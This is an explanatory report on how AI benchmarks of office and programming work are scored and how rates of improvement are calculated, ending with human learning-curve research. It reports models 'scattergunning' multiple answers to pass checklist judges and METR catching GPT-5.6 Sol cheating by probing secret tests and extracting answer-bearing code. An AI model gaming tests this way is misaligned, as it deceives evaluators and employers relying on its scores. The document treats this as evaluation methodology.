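A firm that sends out work without checking it should care most about the 13.4%. If a supervisor has time to read eight versions and can recognise a correct one, the 36.7% is closer to what the firm would get.

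A checklist covers only what its writers thought of. In July 2026, Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, noticed that models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call this "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. It worked because a response met the criteria as long as the correct answer appeared in it. Their example is a financial model with two versions, one based on the median and the other on the mean, where a banker would normally choose one.

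Bennett and colleagues cut the benchmark to 240 tasks and made sure the files pointed to a single answer. They told the models not to hedge, and replaced the judge with one that gives no credit for hedged answers. Some older models scored more than 20% lower than they did under a judge that ignored hedging. The new judge also wrongly fails more items, 8.0% compared with 5.3% before. The clearer tasks raised scores overall, so results from the two versions aren't directly comparable. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page now lists a top score of 84.2%, against 24.0% in the original paper, and an unknown part of that rise comes from the revision.

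Longer checklists leave less out, but work with a fatal error can still score high on them. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking work, uses about 150 criteria per task, weighted from 1 for "nice to have" to 10 for "critical". If the average weight were 4, the weights would add up to 600, and a deliverable that missed one critical item would lose less than 2% of the marks for it. The tester can catch such errors by having an expert read some of the high-scoring deliverables from start to finish.

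### Automatic tests and the people who maintain the code

Programming is easy to score automatically because a program can run the new code and check that it behaves as expected. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems from open-source projects, uses tests from the programmers who originally fixed the problems.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared tests of this kind with a review of the whole product. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 jobs that had taken the maintainers of two large open-source projects 1.3 hours on average. It passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project without substantial extra work.

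Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting errors, and one didn't do its main job properly. METR estimated that each would take 26 minutes to repair, about a third of the time a maintainer had needed for a whole job. The estimates are rough, and both projects have unusually high standards.

METR (2026) followed this with a larger study of SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes to the code) from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They also reviewed 47 patches by people that the projects had already accepted, and METR didn't tell them which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR treated this as the best achievable score, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

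Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or failed to solve the problem. When METR converted the results into time horizons, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

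The study provides much weaker evidence about the pace of improvement. Scores based on the maintainers' judgments rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR calls this weak evidence of slower progress. A trend in test scores across release dates may therefore overstate what models can do at each date but still get the rate of improvement roughly right.

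Both METR studies used models that are now old. FrontierCode, a later benchmark of 150 open-source jobs on Mercor's page, scores patches on whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Opus 5.5 gets 54.6% on FrontierCode and 98.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which scores patches with tests. The jobs and the model's settings differ between the two benchmarks, so this doesn't replicate METR's result, but it suggests that newer models also do much better when judged by tests than by a maintainer's standard.

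Expert reviewers are also imperfect judges. The maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches, all of which had once been judged good enough, so some of their decisions must reflect personal taste or changed standards. METR found this by mixing the human patches in with the rest, and any tester who uses expert reviewers can do the same. The tests were seldom too strict. Of 27 problems on which a model's patch had failed the tests, METR found only one where the maintainers would have accepted the patch.

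### What to do with cheating

A model can also pass a test without doing the work. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating when the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In June 2026, METR reported that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and its reviewers then decide how to score them.

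They have three options. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four successes by cheating. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the tester discards those four runs, the rate is three out of six, or 50%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice has an enormous effect on the 50% time horizon:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
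|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting figures robust.

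For an employer, counting cheating as failure is the sensible default, since copying from an answer key is no use on a job that doesn't have one. But the best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a tester should report the wording along with the score. None of the three options helps with undetected cheating, which always counts as success.

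### Ten reports and three pass marks

The sales reports from the first section illustrate the effect of the pass mark. Suppose Model A and Model B each prepare the same ten reports, and Model B was released a year after Model A. A program checks whether the totals match the accounts, and a supervisor records the minutes needed to make each report fit to send. The figures are invented.

| Report | Model A: totals | Model A: minutes to correct | Model B: totals | Model B: minutes to correct |
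|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | right | 0 |
| 2 | right | 20 | right | 0 |
| 3 | right | 25 | right | 10 |
| 4 | right | 50 | right | 15 |
| 5 | right | 60 | right | 20 |
| 6 | right | 90 | right | 25 |
| 7 | wrong | 10 | right | 5 |
| 8 | wrong | 120 | right | 45 |
| 9 | wrong | 150 | wrong | 100 |
| 10 | wrong | 180 | wrong | 120 |

The company could pass a report if its totals are right, if the supervisor can correct it within 30 minutes, or only if it is ready to send as it stands.

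| Pass mark | Model A | Model B | Gain in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals are right | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Needs 30 minutes of correction at most | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Ready to send | 10% | 20% | 10 points |

The reports are the same in every row, but Model A's score ranges from 10% to 60%, and the fastest of the three rates of improvement is three times the slowest. Model B's gain is largest with the 30-minute limit because several of its reports moved from just above it to below it. With a 60-minute limit, Model A would score 60% and Model B 80%, and the gain would drop to 20 points.

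The pass marks also can't be ranked from easy to hard. Model A's seventh report fails the automatic check because of a wrong total, but the supervisor can fix it in 10 minutes. Its sixth report has correct totals but needs an hour and a half of work on the commentary.

It helps to publish the correction minutes as well as the scores, so that readers can apply whatever pass mark suits their own office. The supervisor spends 705 minutes correcting Model A's reports and 340 minutes correcting Model B's. This fall of just over half doesn't depend on where the pass mark is set.

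### A pass mark for junior work

The Remote Labor Index and METR's maintainers both judge AI output as finished professional work. But a junior employee's draft usually goes to a supervisor first, and getting comments back doesn't mean the draft failed. METR similarly notes that the models in its larger study had only one attempt, while human developers normally revise their code after feedback.

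The 30-minute mark is therefore the closest of the three to how an office treats a junior's report. A draft is worth having if reading and correcting it takes less time than writing the report. If the supervisor could write it in three hours, a draft that takes 30 minutes to read and 25 to correct saves about two hours. Reading time is easy to forget, and so are errors the supervisor misses. The wrong total in Model A's seventh report takes 10 minutes to fix, but someone has to find it first, so the tester should also check for errors that remain after the supervisor's corrections.

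New employees have to meet the same pass marks as the models. Suppose new analysts prepare the ten reports, and five have the right totals, eight need no more than 30 minutes of correction, and one is ready to send. Model B does better on two of these measures, with eight reports that have the right totals and two that are ready to send. But only seven of its reports can be corrected within 30 minutes, one fewer than the analysts' eight. A company that replaced the analysts because of the automatic check on totals would get fewer usable drafts.

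## Calculating how fast AI systems improve

To calculate a rate of improvement, a tester needs the scores and release dates of at least two AI models. The simplest rate is the change in score divided by the time between the releases. For the ten sales reports, the rate under the 30-minute limit was 30 points a year.

This works for two neighbouring models but not for a long series. Models from five years ago score near zero on a test that is hard enough for this year's models, and new models score nearly 100% on a test that suited the old ones. METR instead uses tasks of very different lengths and calculates how long a task each model can complete.

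### From success rates to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues gave models tasks that take skilled people between one second and 30 hours. Each model attempted each task several times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each model's results. The curve shows the model's chance of success, which falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks towards 0% on very long ones.

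It becomes a straight line on a scale of *log-odds*, the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, because the two rates are equal and the logarithm of 1 is 0. At 80%, successes are four times as common as failures, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. With task lengths in base-2 logarithms, METR's model is:

log-odds of success = slope × (log₂ of the 50% horizon − log₂ of the task's length)

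The program finds two numbers for each AI model. The *50% horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The slope is how much the model's log-odds fall each time the task length doubles.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. To raise its log-odds from 0 to 1.39, the tester has to halve the task length 1.39 ÷ 0.6 = 2.31 times. Four hours halved 2.31 times is about 48 minutes, which is the model's 80% horizon. The same formula gives its success rate at any other length:

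| Task length | 15 min | 48 min | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 92% | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

The hours in a 4-hour horizon are the time a person would take, not the time the model works. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies from one 4-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of a little over 2 hours succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

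Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the following horizons, which it took from METR's data file on 6 October 2026. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) |
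| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. The formula can produce this pattern by itself, so the shorter 80% horizon doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 4.6 is less reliable on short jobs. One of the method's authors explains in a note for METR (2026) that two numbers aren't enough to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. A model that gets better at very long tasks can therefore get a flatter curve and a shorter 80% horizon.

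Failures on very easy tasks can raise a model's estimated 50% horizon, because they make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR (2026) altered Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

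For work that nobody will check, an employer would want something closer to a 99% horizon. The formula gives 1.2 minutes for the model with the 4-hour horizon, but this figure means little. According to an estimate in the note on limitations, measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. If 2% of them were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

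### From horizons to a doubling time

METR's January 2026 table lists horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The second figure is 5.33 times the first, or 2.42 doublings (2^2.42 = 5.33). The releases were 273 days apart, so the horizon doubled every 273 ÷ 2.42 = 113 days.

A doubling time calculated from two models depends heavily on which two are used. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, and has a horizon of 214 minutes in the same table. The doubling time is 89 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 and 188 days from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5. The apparent halving in the speed of progress that autumn may be due to an overestimate of GPT-5's horizon, which has a confidence interval of 117 to 480 minutes.

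METR uses more of the data. It plots the logarithm of the horizon against the release date for each model that was the best at its release, and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time, which depends on where the line starts and which tasks the models attempted:

| Models included | Original tasks | Tasks from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
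| Released since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The two figures in the top row are the same partly because METR couldn't retest its three oldest models and carried their old horizons over.)

Later starting dates give shorter doubling times, so either progress has sped up or the measurements make it look that way. METR's long tasks could be distorting the measurements. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more have times measured from people doing them, and staff estimated the rest. If those estimates are too long, the hours credited to recent models are too high. Tom Cunningham of METR has made this point about the apparent acceleration in 2025, according to the METR note.

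METR's changes to its tasks also made the trend steeper. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 then fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones.

The choice of benchmark can matter even more. For models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days on METR's tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. They suggest that SWE-bench's time estimates, which assume someone who knows the code well, may be too short, especially for easy tasks. Suppose an easy task would take an outsider 40 minutes and a hard one 4 hours, but annotators estimated 10 minutes and 4 hours. If models progressed from the easy task to the hard one, their horizon would appear to rise 24-fold when the real rise was sixfold.

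In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its fitting program. The program had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 320 minutes to about 294. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed at 60 minutes, the doubling time between the two models rises from 113 days to 119. According to Metavert, METR's current line for models released since 2023, which also includes newer models, has a doubling time of 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158.

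These differences in doubling time change any forecast made by extending the line. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and reaching a working month, or 167 hours, would take 3.8 more doublings. A model would reach that horizon in early 2027 at 89 days per doubling, in mid-2027 at 129 days, and in early 2028 at 196 days. The line may also not stay straight. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, finds that four reasonable trend shapes fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts.

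### The top of METR's scale

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours. Because so few of the tasks are long, a handful of results can greatly change a strong model's horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon using only its private tasks, the figure dropped from 12 hours to a little over 7, mainly because this excluded a set of public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop merely shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

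The task lengths are also uncertain. METR calculates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of staff estimates within a factor of 4. The longest times in a noisy list are likely to be overestimates. Allowing for this might lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, although METR says the size of the adjustment is very uncertain.

The 17.4-hour horizon that METR added on 8 May 2026 for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview is already past the limit. It was still the latest addition when Metavert checked on 6 October. METR's June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol don't help because they depend heavily on how cheating is treated. The published horizons therefore can't show whether progress since the spring of 2026 has been faster or slower than before.

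METR's horizons are also hard to apply to office work because its tasks are mostly programming. The same author's note says horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a program's menus, are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar formula to nine other benchmarks and suggests that horizons may be growing exponentially even where they are still seconds or minutes long. But many of those horizons fall outside the range of task lengths in the benchmark, so they depend more on the fitted curve than on measured results.

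### Why percentage points mislead

Most tests of office work report the share of tasks a model does well enough, and people usually compare these shares by subtracting one from another. Two of the benchmarks already described show the drawback of subtracting.

| Benchmark | Earlier best | Later best | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, automation rate | 2.5% (Manus) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) | 13.3 | 2.0 |
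| GDPval, win-or-tie rate | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 26.4 | 1.1 |

GDPval's gain is twice as large as the Remote Labor Index's in percentage points. But on the Remote Labor Index, the best agent went from one success for every 39 failures to one for every 5.3, so its odds of success rose more than sevenfold. On GDPval, the odds roughly tripled, from 0.9 to 2.8 successes for each failure. The last column gives the natural logarithms of these two factors, 2.0 and 1.1.

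Changes in percentage points can mislead because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. A model at 2.5% can't fall by more than 2.5 points, and one at 97% can't rise by more than 3, however much it improves. The same gain of 1.1 in log-odds raises a score from 50% to 75%, but from 2.5% to only about 7%. Measuring gains in log-odds removes this distortion, but it doesn't make two benchmarks equally hard. For an employer who wants to know how much more work gets done, the plain percentage is better.

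Calculating a rate also requires dividing the gain by time. The Remote Labor Index scores are about nine months apart, from October 2025 to July 2026, while the two GDPval models came out about four months apart, in August and December 2025. The gain per month is 0.22 on the Remote Labor Index and nearly 0.3 on GDPval, so it is again larger on GDPval.

Neither lead is secure. Scale AI gives no confidence intervals for its automation rates, but a rough interval for the gain can be calculated from the project counts. Manus succeeded on 6 of 240 projects (2.5%) and Fable 5 on 38 (15.8%). Treating the two results as independent gives a gain of 2.0 in log-odds, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the uncertainty comes from Manus's six successes, since two or three more or fewer would have changed the starting rate considerably.

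The rise in Remote Labor Index scores also reflects better scaffolds. In the latest round, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours instead of the original one hour, and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. It raised the budget per project from $30 to $50, or to $150 for Fable 5 because that model costs more to run. It also added a second agent that inspects each deliverable as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. The Center reports that this loop improves results.

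Claude Opus 4.8, with the same kind of setup but a $50 spending limit, scored 8.3%. The step from there to Fable 5's 15.8% is 0.7 in log-odds and is better evidence of progress between models, even though the limits differ. Nobody has published a score for Manus with the new setup, so the rest of the rise could have come from better models, better scaffolds or both.

Mixing two measures of GDPval performance can misstate how much AI systems have improved. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark shows the share of outright wins by default and offers wins plus ties as an option. Comparing GPT-5.2 Pro's 60% of outright wins with Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6%, which includes ties, gives a gain of 12 points instead of 26.

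### Sixty thousand ratings by workers

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested AI on a far wider range of work than METR or GDPval. The researchers, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started from the O\*NET task list and used GPT-4 to pick out the tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. They then used GPT-5 to turn each task into self-contained assignments of about 150 words. They had 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, write answers of up to 700 words.

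US workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation judged the answers without being told that AI had written them. Each worker read five answers to the same assignment, estimated how long it would take a person, and rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Not useful without substantial or complete rework |
| 4–6 | Useful after editing |
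| 7 | Usable as it stands, and just good enough |
| 8 | Usable as it stands, and as good as an average worker's |
| 9 | Usable as it stands, and better than an average worker's |

The researchers threw out and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of careless or contradictory responses and other faults. The final dataset had 60,845 ratings covering 12,078 assignments and 6,648 O\*NET tasks. Across all models, 60% of the models' answers got at least a 7, about 50% got at least an 8, and 27% got a 9.

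These scores were only slightly lower for longer tasks. The table compares the researchers' fitted curve for a rating of 7 or more with the METR-style curve from the earlier example, which had a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6.

| Time a person needs | MIT survey, all models | METR-style curve, 4-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 77% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 31% |
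| 100 hours | 50% | 6% |

Mertens and colleagues call the pattern in METR's data a "crashing wave". As the steep curve moves to the right, models quickly go from failing to succeeding at tasks of a given length. They see a "rising tide" in their own data, with slow gains on tasks of every length at once. Newer models beat older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, while larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

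Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate rose from 60% to just over 70% on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Across tasks of different lengths, success rates rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year, and the failure rate was on course to halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

Mertens and colleagues forecast that by 2030 the best models will produce usable answers to most of these assignments 88% to 97% of the time, and work as good as an average employee's 85% to 96% of the time. In the second quarter of 2024, a task of median length had a success rate of about 57%, which is 0.27 in log-odds. The best models gained 0.41 a year, and adding that gain for five and a half years gives log-odds of about 2.5, or a 93% success rate. The forecast extends a trend of about 15 months by more than four years. They describe it as an upper bound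 because growth in computing power may slow. No model in the survey is newer than August 2025, so ratings of models released since then would already be a useful check.

The survey also shows that a doubling time from one study can be misleading when applied to another. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task AI can complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, or about 82 days. That is faster than METR's 89 days, but success on any given task rises much more slowly in the survey. On a METR-style curve with a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of 131 days, if a model succeeds at half of all 4-hour tasks, its successor a year later would succeed at 84%. In the MIT data, success rises from 50% to only 60% over the same period.

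The doubling time is short because the curve is flat. When success barely depends on task length, a small rise in the curve moves its crossing point to much longer tasks. The researchers prefer to report yearly changes in success for this reason, and their revision supports this choice. In the first version of the study, based on about 17,000 ratings, Mertens and colleagues reported yearly gains of 8 to 11 points and a doubling time of 3.8 months. With more data, the yearly gains hardly changed, but the doubling time fell by more than a quarter.

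### Why one curve is flat and the other steep

Mertens and colleagues measure how steeply success falls with each tenfold increase in task length. They find a slope of 0.27 in their own data and 1.08 in METR's. Making a task ten times longer lowers a 60% success rate to 53% with the first slope and to 34% with the second. The recent models in METR's data file have even steeper slopes, roughly 1.4 to 2.2, judging by the gaps between their 50% and 80% horizons.

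METR's suite includes tasks that take a few seconds. Models almost always get these right, and O\*NET has no equivalent tasks. But when the MIT researchers removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope fell only from 1.08 to 0.99.

Bad estimates of task length would also flatten a curve, since they mix short tasks with long ones. The researchers simulated this and found that the median estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn METR's slope into theirs. METR's own figures imply smaller typical errors, of about 1.7 times for one person's timed attempt and 2 times for a staff estimate. Workers who guess a time for a short written scenario may be less accurate, but probably not by enough to explain the difference in slope.

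Mixing weak and strong models doesn't account for the difference either, because the curves for individual models in the survey are nearly all flat too. Subject matter also doesn't explain it, because the survey's computing and mathematical tasks, which are closest to METR's, have a slope of only 0.29.

That last result may partly reflect what the models had to produce. An 8-hour METR task might require a program that runs 30 times faster, and one serious bug can make the attempt fail. In the MIT survey, a 20-hour computing task is described in a paragraph, and the model replies with at most 700 words. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should hurt long tasks most and so make the curve steeper. The limit could also make the curve flatter, if raters accept a good outline of 20 hours' work because the full work wouldn't fit.

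Inconsistent ratings could also flatten the curve. If the true share of acceptable answers fell from 90% on short tasks to 10% on long ones, but raters misjudged 30% of answers at random, the observed rates would be 66% and 34%. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause, since workers who passed every attention check produced the same slope as those who failed one. It is harder to rule out that careful raters found the answers difficult to judge. The researchers could test for this by hiding some human answers of known quality among the AI's.

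But the format and the raters can't fully explain the flat curve, because the Remote Labor Index has one too, and its agents hand in complete deliverables. The Center for AI Safety found that success there stays level or rises slightly as projects get longer, and decided against calculating a time horizon. The curve is rough, with at most 38 successes per model, but a slope like METR's should have been visible. OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, the collection of freelance software jobs. The METR note mentions this result and says its author still doesn't know the reason.

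The most likely explanation is that length is a good guide to difficulty only among tasks of a similar kind. In METR's suite, a longer task usually has more steps that depend on one another. Freelance projects differ in other ways that affect difficulty more. The Center's examples are transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly but models still can't do, and digital art, which takes a person hours and a model minutes. A junior employee's weekly work is more like the freelance projects than METR's suite. For office work, the change in success rate on a fixed set of tasks is therefore a safer measure than a time horizon, unless the tester has first shown that longer tasks in the set are harder for models.

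### Checking a rate before using it

A tester who changes the tasks should rerun some of the old models on the new ones. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes on METR's original suite, but 3.6 minutes on the new one. When both models are measured on the new suite, the doubling time from that version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 is 116 days. If METR had tested only Opus 4.5 on the new suite and kept the old figure for GPT-4, it would have calculated 143 days.

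The scaffold can also affect a model's measured horizon. METR ran five models on identical tasks with its old testing software and its replacement. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes with the old software and 164 with the new, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6. METR attributes much of this to chance, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse with the new software. Newer models may need newer scaffolds to do their best, so the fairest approach is to report two series, one with a fixed scaffold and one with the best scaffold available for each model.

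Keeping the judge fixed is also sensible, but a fixed AI judge can still mismeasure improvement. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with people on four earlier agents, which had passed 3.3% of projects on average. The automated judge then scored Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human judges scored it at 8.3%. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, but its score implied a rise three times as large as the human score did.

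Confidence intervals matter most for small tests. With the 30-minute limit, the number of sales reports that passed rose from 4 out of 10 to 7 out of 10, a gain of 1.25 in log-odds. If the results are independent, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 3.1, so ten reports are too few to show that Model B is better. With a hundred reports and the same pass rates, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.8.

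The tester should also state how many tasks every model failed and how many every model passed, because these tasks add nothing to the measured gain, however much the models have changed. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar complaint about METR's original suite. The best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and only 14 of the suite's tasks fell in that range.

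## How fast people improve in a new job

A tester comparing AI models with people needs to know how fast both improve. Psychologists measure human improvement by timing volunteers who repeat a small task many times, which shows most clearly how the rate of improvement changes with practice. Economists use company records of each employee's monthly output after joining, which show how much people improve in a real job.

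### The power law of practice

People who repeat a task get faster, quickly at first and then more slowly. Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom proposed that one formula describes this for very different skills. They set it out in the opening chapter of a volume of conference papers edited by Anderson (1981), with examples that included making cigars and reading upside-down text. Their *power law of practice* is:

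time on attempt n = floor + excess × n^(−rate)

The floor is the shortest time the person can reach, and the excess is the time above the floor on the first attempt. Suppose a clerk takes 60 minutes to process her first insurance claim and could never do one in less than 20. Her excess is 40 minutes. With a rate of 0.5, her time above the floor halves each time the number of claims quadruples, so it is 20 minutes on the 4th claim, 10 on the 16th and 5 on the 64th.

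The main rival is an exponential curve:

time on attempt n = floor + excess × e^(−rate × (n − 1))

Here the excess halves after a fixed number of further attempts. At a rate of 0.231, it halves every three claims. The table shows the clerk's time in minutes under each formula.

| Claim number | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 60 | 40 | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 |
| Exponential | 60 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 21 | 20 |

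The two curves give the same times for the 1st and 4th claims, so a supervisor who had timed only those two couldn't tell which curve the clerk was following. By the 16th claim, she has almost reached her best time on the exponential curve, while on the power law she is still 10 minutes above it and will keep getting faster for years.

### How averaging changes the curve

Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) argued that individuals follow exponential curves and that the power law appears when researchers average their curves. This can happen with just two clerks. Both start out taking 40 minutes longer per claim than they eventually will, but the fast learner's excess halves with every claim and the slow learner's halves every four claims.

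| Excess time in minutes | Claim 1 | Claim 5 | Claim 9 | Claim 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 40 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Slow learner | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Average | 40 | 11.3 | 5.1 | 2.5 |

Every four claims, the fast learner's remaining excess time falls by 94% and the slow learner's falls by 50%. Their average falls by 72% over the first four claims, 55% over the next four and 51% over the four after that. The decline slows because the fast learner soon has almost no time left to save, so the average then depends mostly on the slow learner. In a large group with many learning rates, this slowdown lasts much longer, and the average can look like a power law.

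The three researchers returned to the question with Nathan Evans in *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018). In both older formulas, the gains are largest at the very beginning. But for a clear majority of the types of experiment the researchers examined, the paper supports a "delayed exponential", in which people improve slowly at first and then faster. A new employee who spends the first week finding out where everything is might show the same delay.

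One person's progress is also less smooth than these formulas predict. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) followed a fairly long period of practice on a simple assembly task and found slumps and breakthroughs. The researchers traced one slump to a mismatch between the person's skill level and the surroundings in which they were using it. An analyst could have a similar slump after learning a faster method for building reports, if the method doesn't yet suit the office's old template. If her manager compared only the month before the slump with a month during it, he would conclude that she was getting worse.

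### Windshield installers

*Tenure and Output* (Shaw and Lazear, 2007) measured improvement in a real job using records from Safelite, then the largest installer of car glass in the United States. Installers typically worked alone, so the company knew how many windshields each person had fitted. The records cover 3,707 workers from January 1994 to July 1995. To study the first months in the job, the researchers focused on 1,225 workers who joined during that period.

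The researchers compared each installer's output across months, so weak installers leaving couldn't inflate the gain. During the same period, Safelite gradually moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates, a payment for each windshield with a guaranteed minimum. The table gives the monthly estimates as percentages of installers' later output, reached after a year for those who joined on hourly pay and after six months for those who joined on piece rates.

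| Month in the job | Joined on hourly pay | Joined on piece rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 65% |
| 2 | 76% | 87% |
| 3 | 85% | 91% |
| 4 | 91% | 95% |
| 5 | 94% | 99% |
| 6 | 95% | 103% |

Going from 58% to 100% is a rise of 73%, and going from 65% to 100% is a rise of about 55%. Most of the improvement came very early. Installers on hourly pay fitted 31% more windshields in their second month than in their first, but only about 4% more in their twelfth month than in their sixth.

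Shaw and Lazear give a different headline figure, a 53% rise in output. Their working paper gives the period as one year, and the journal version, *Tenure and output* (2008), gives it as eight months. They seem to have reported a shortfall as a gain. The 53% is a weighted average of 62% and 37%, which match how far first-month output fell below later output in their separate analyses of the two pay schemes. An installer who starts 53% below the later level has to more than double output to reach it. The 62% also comes from an imprecise estimate, so the combined analysis behind the table is a better guide.

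Some of the improvement may come from effort rather than skill. When Safelite moved existing installers to piece rates, their output rose by about 18%, although they already knew how to do the work. New installers on hourly pay may also have worked harder once they saw that people who kept their jobs earned more. The output figures can't separate the effect of extra effort from that of learning.

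### Customer-support agents, with and without AI

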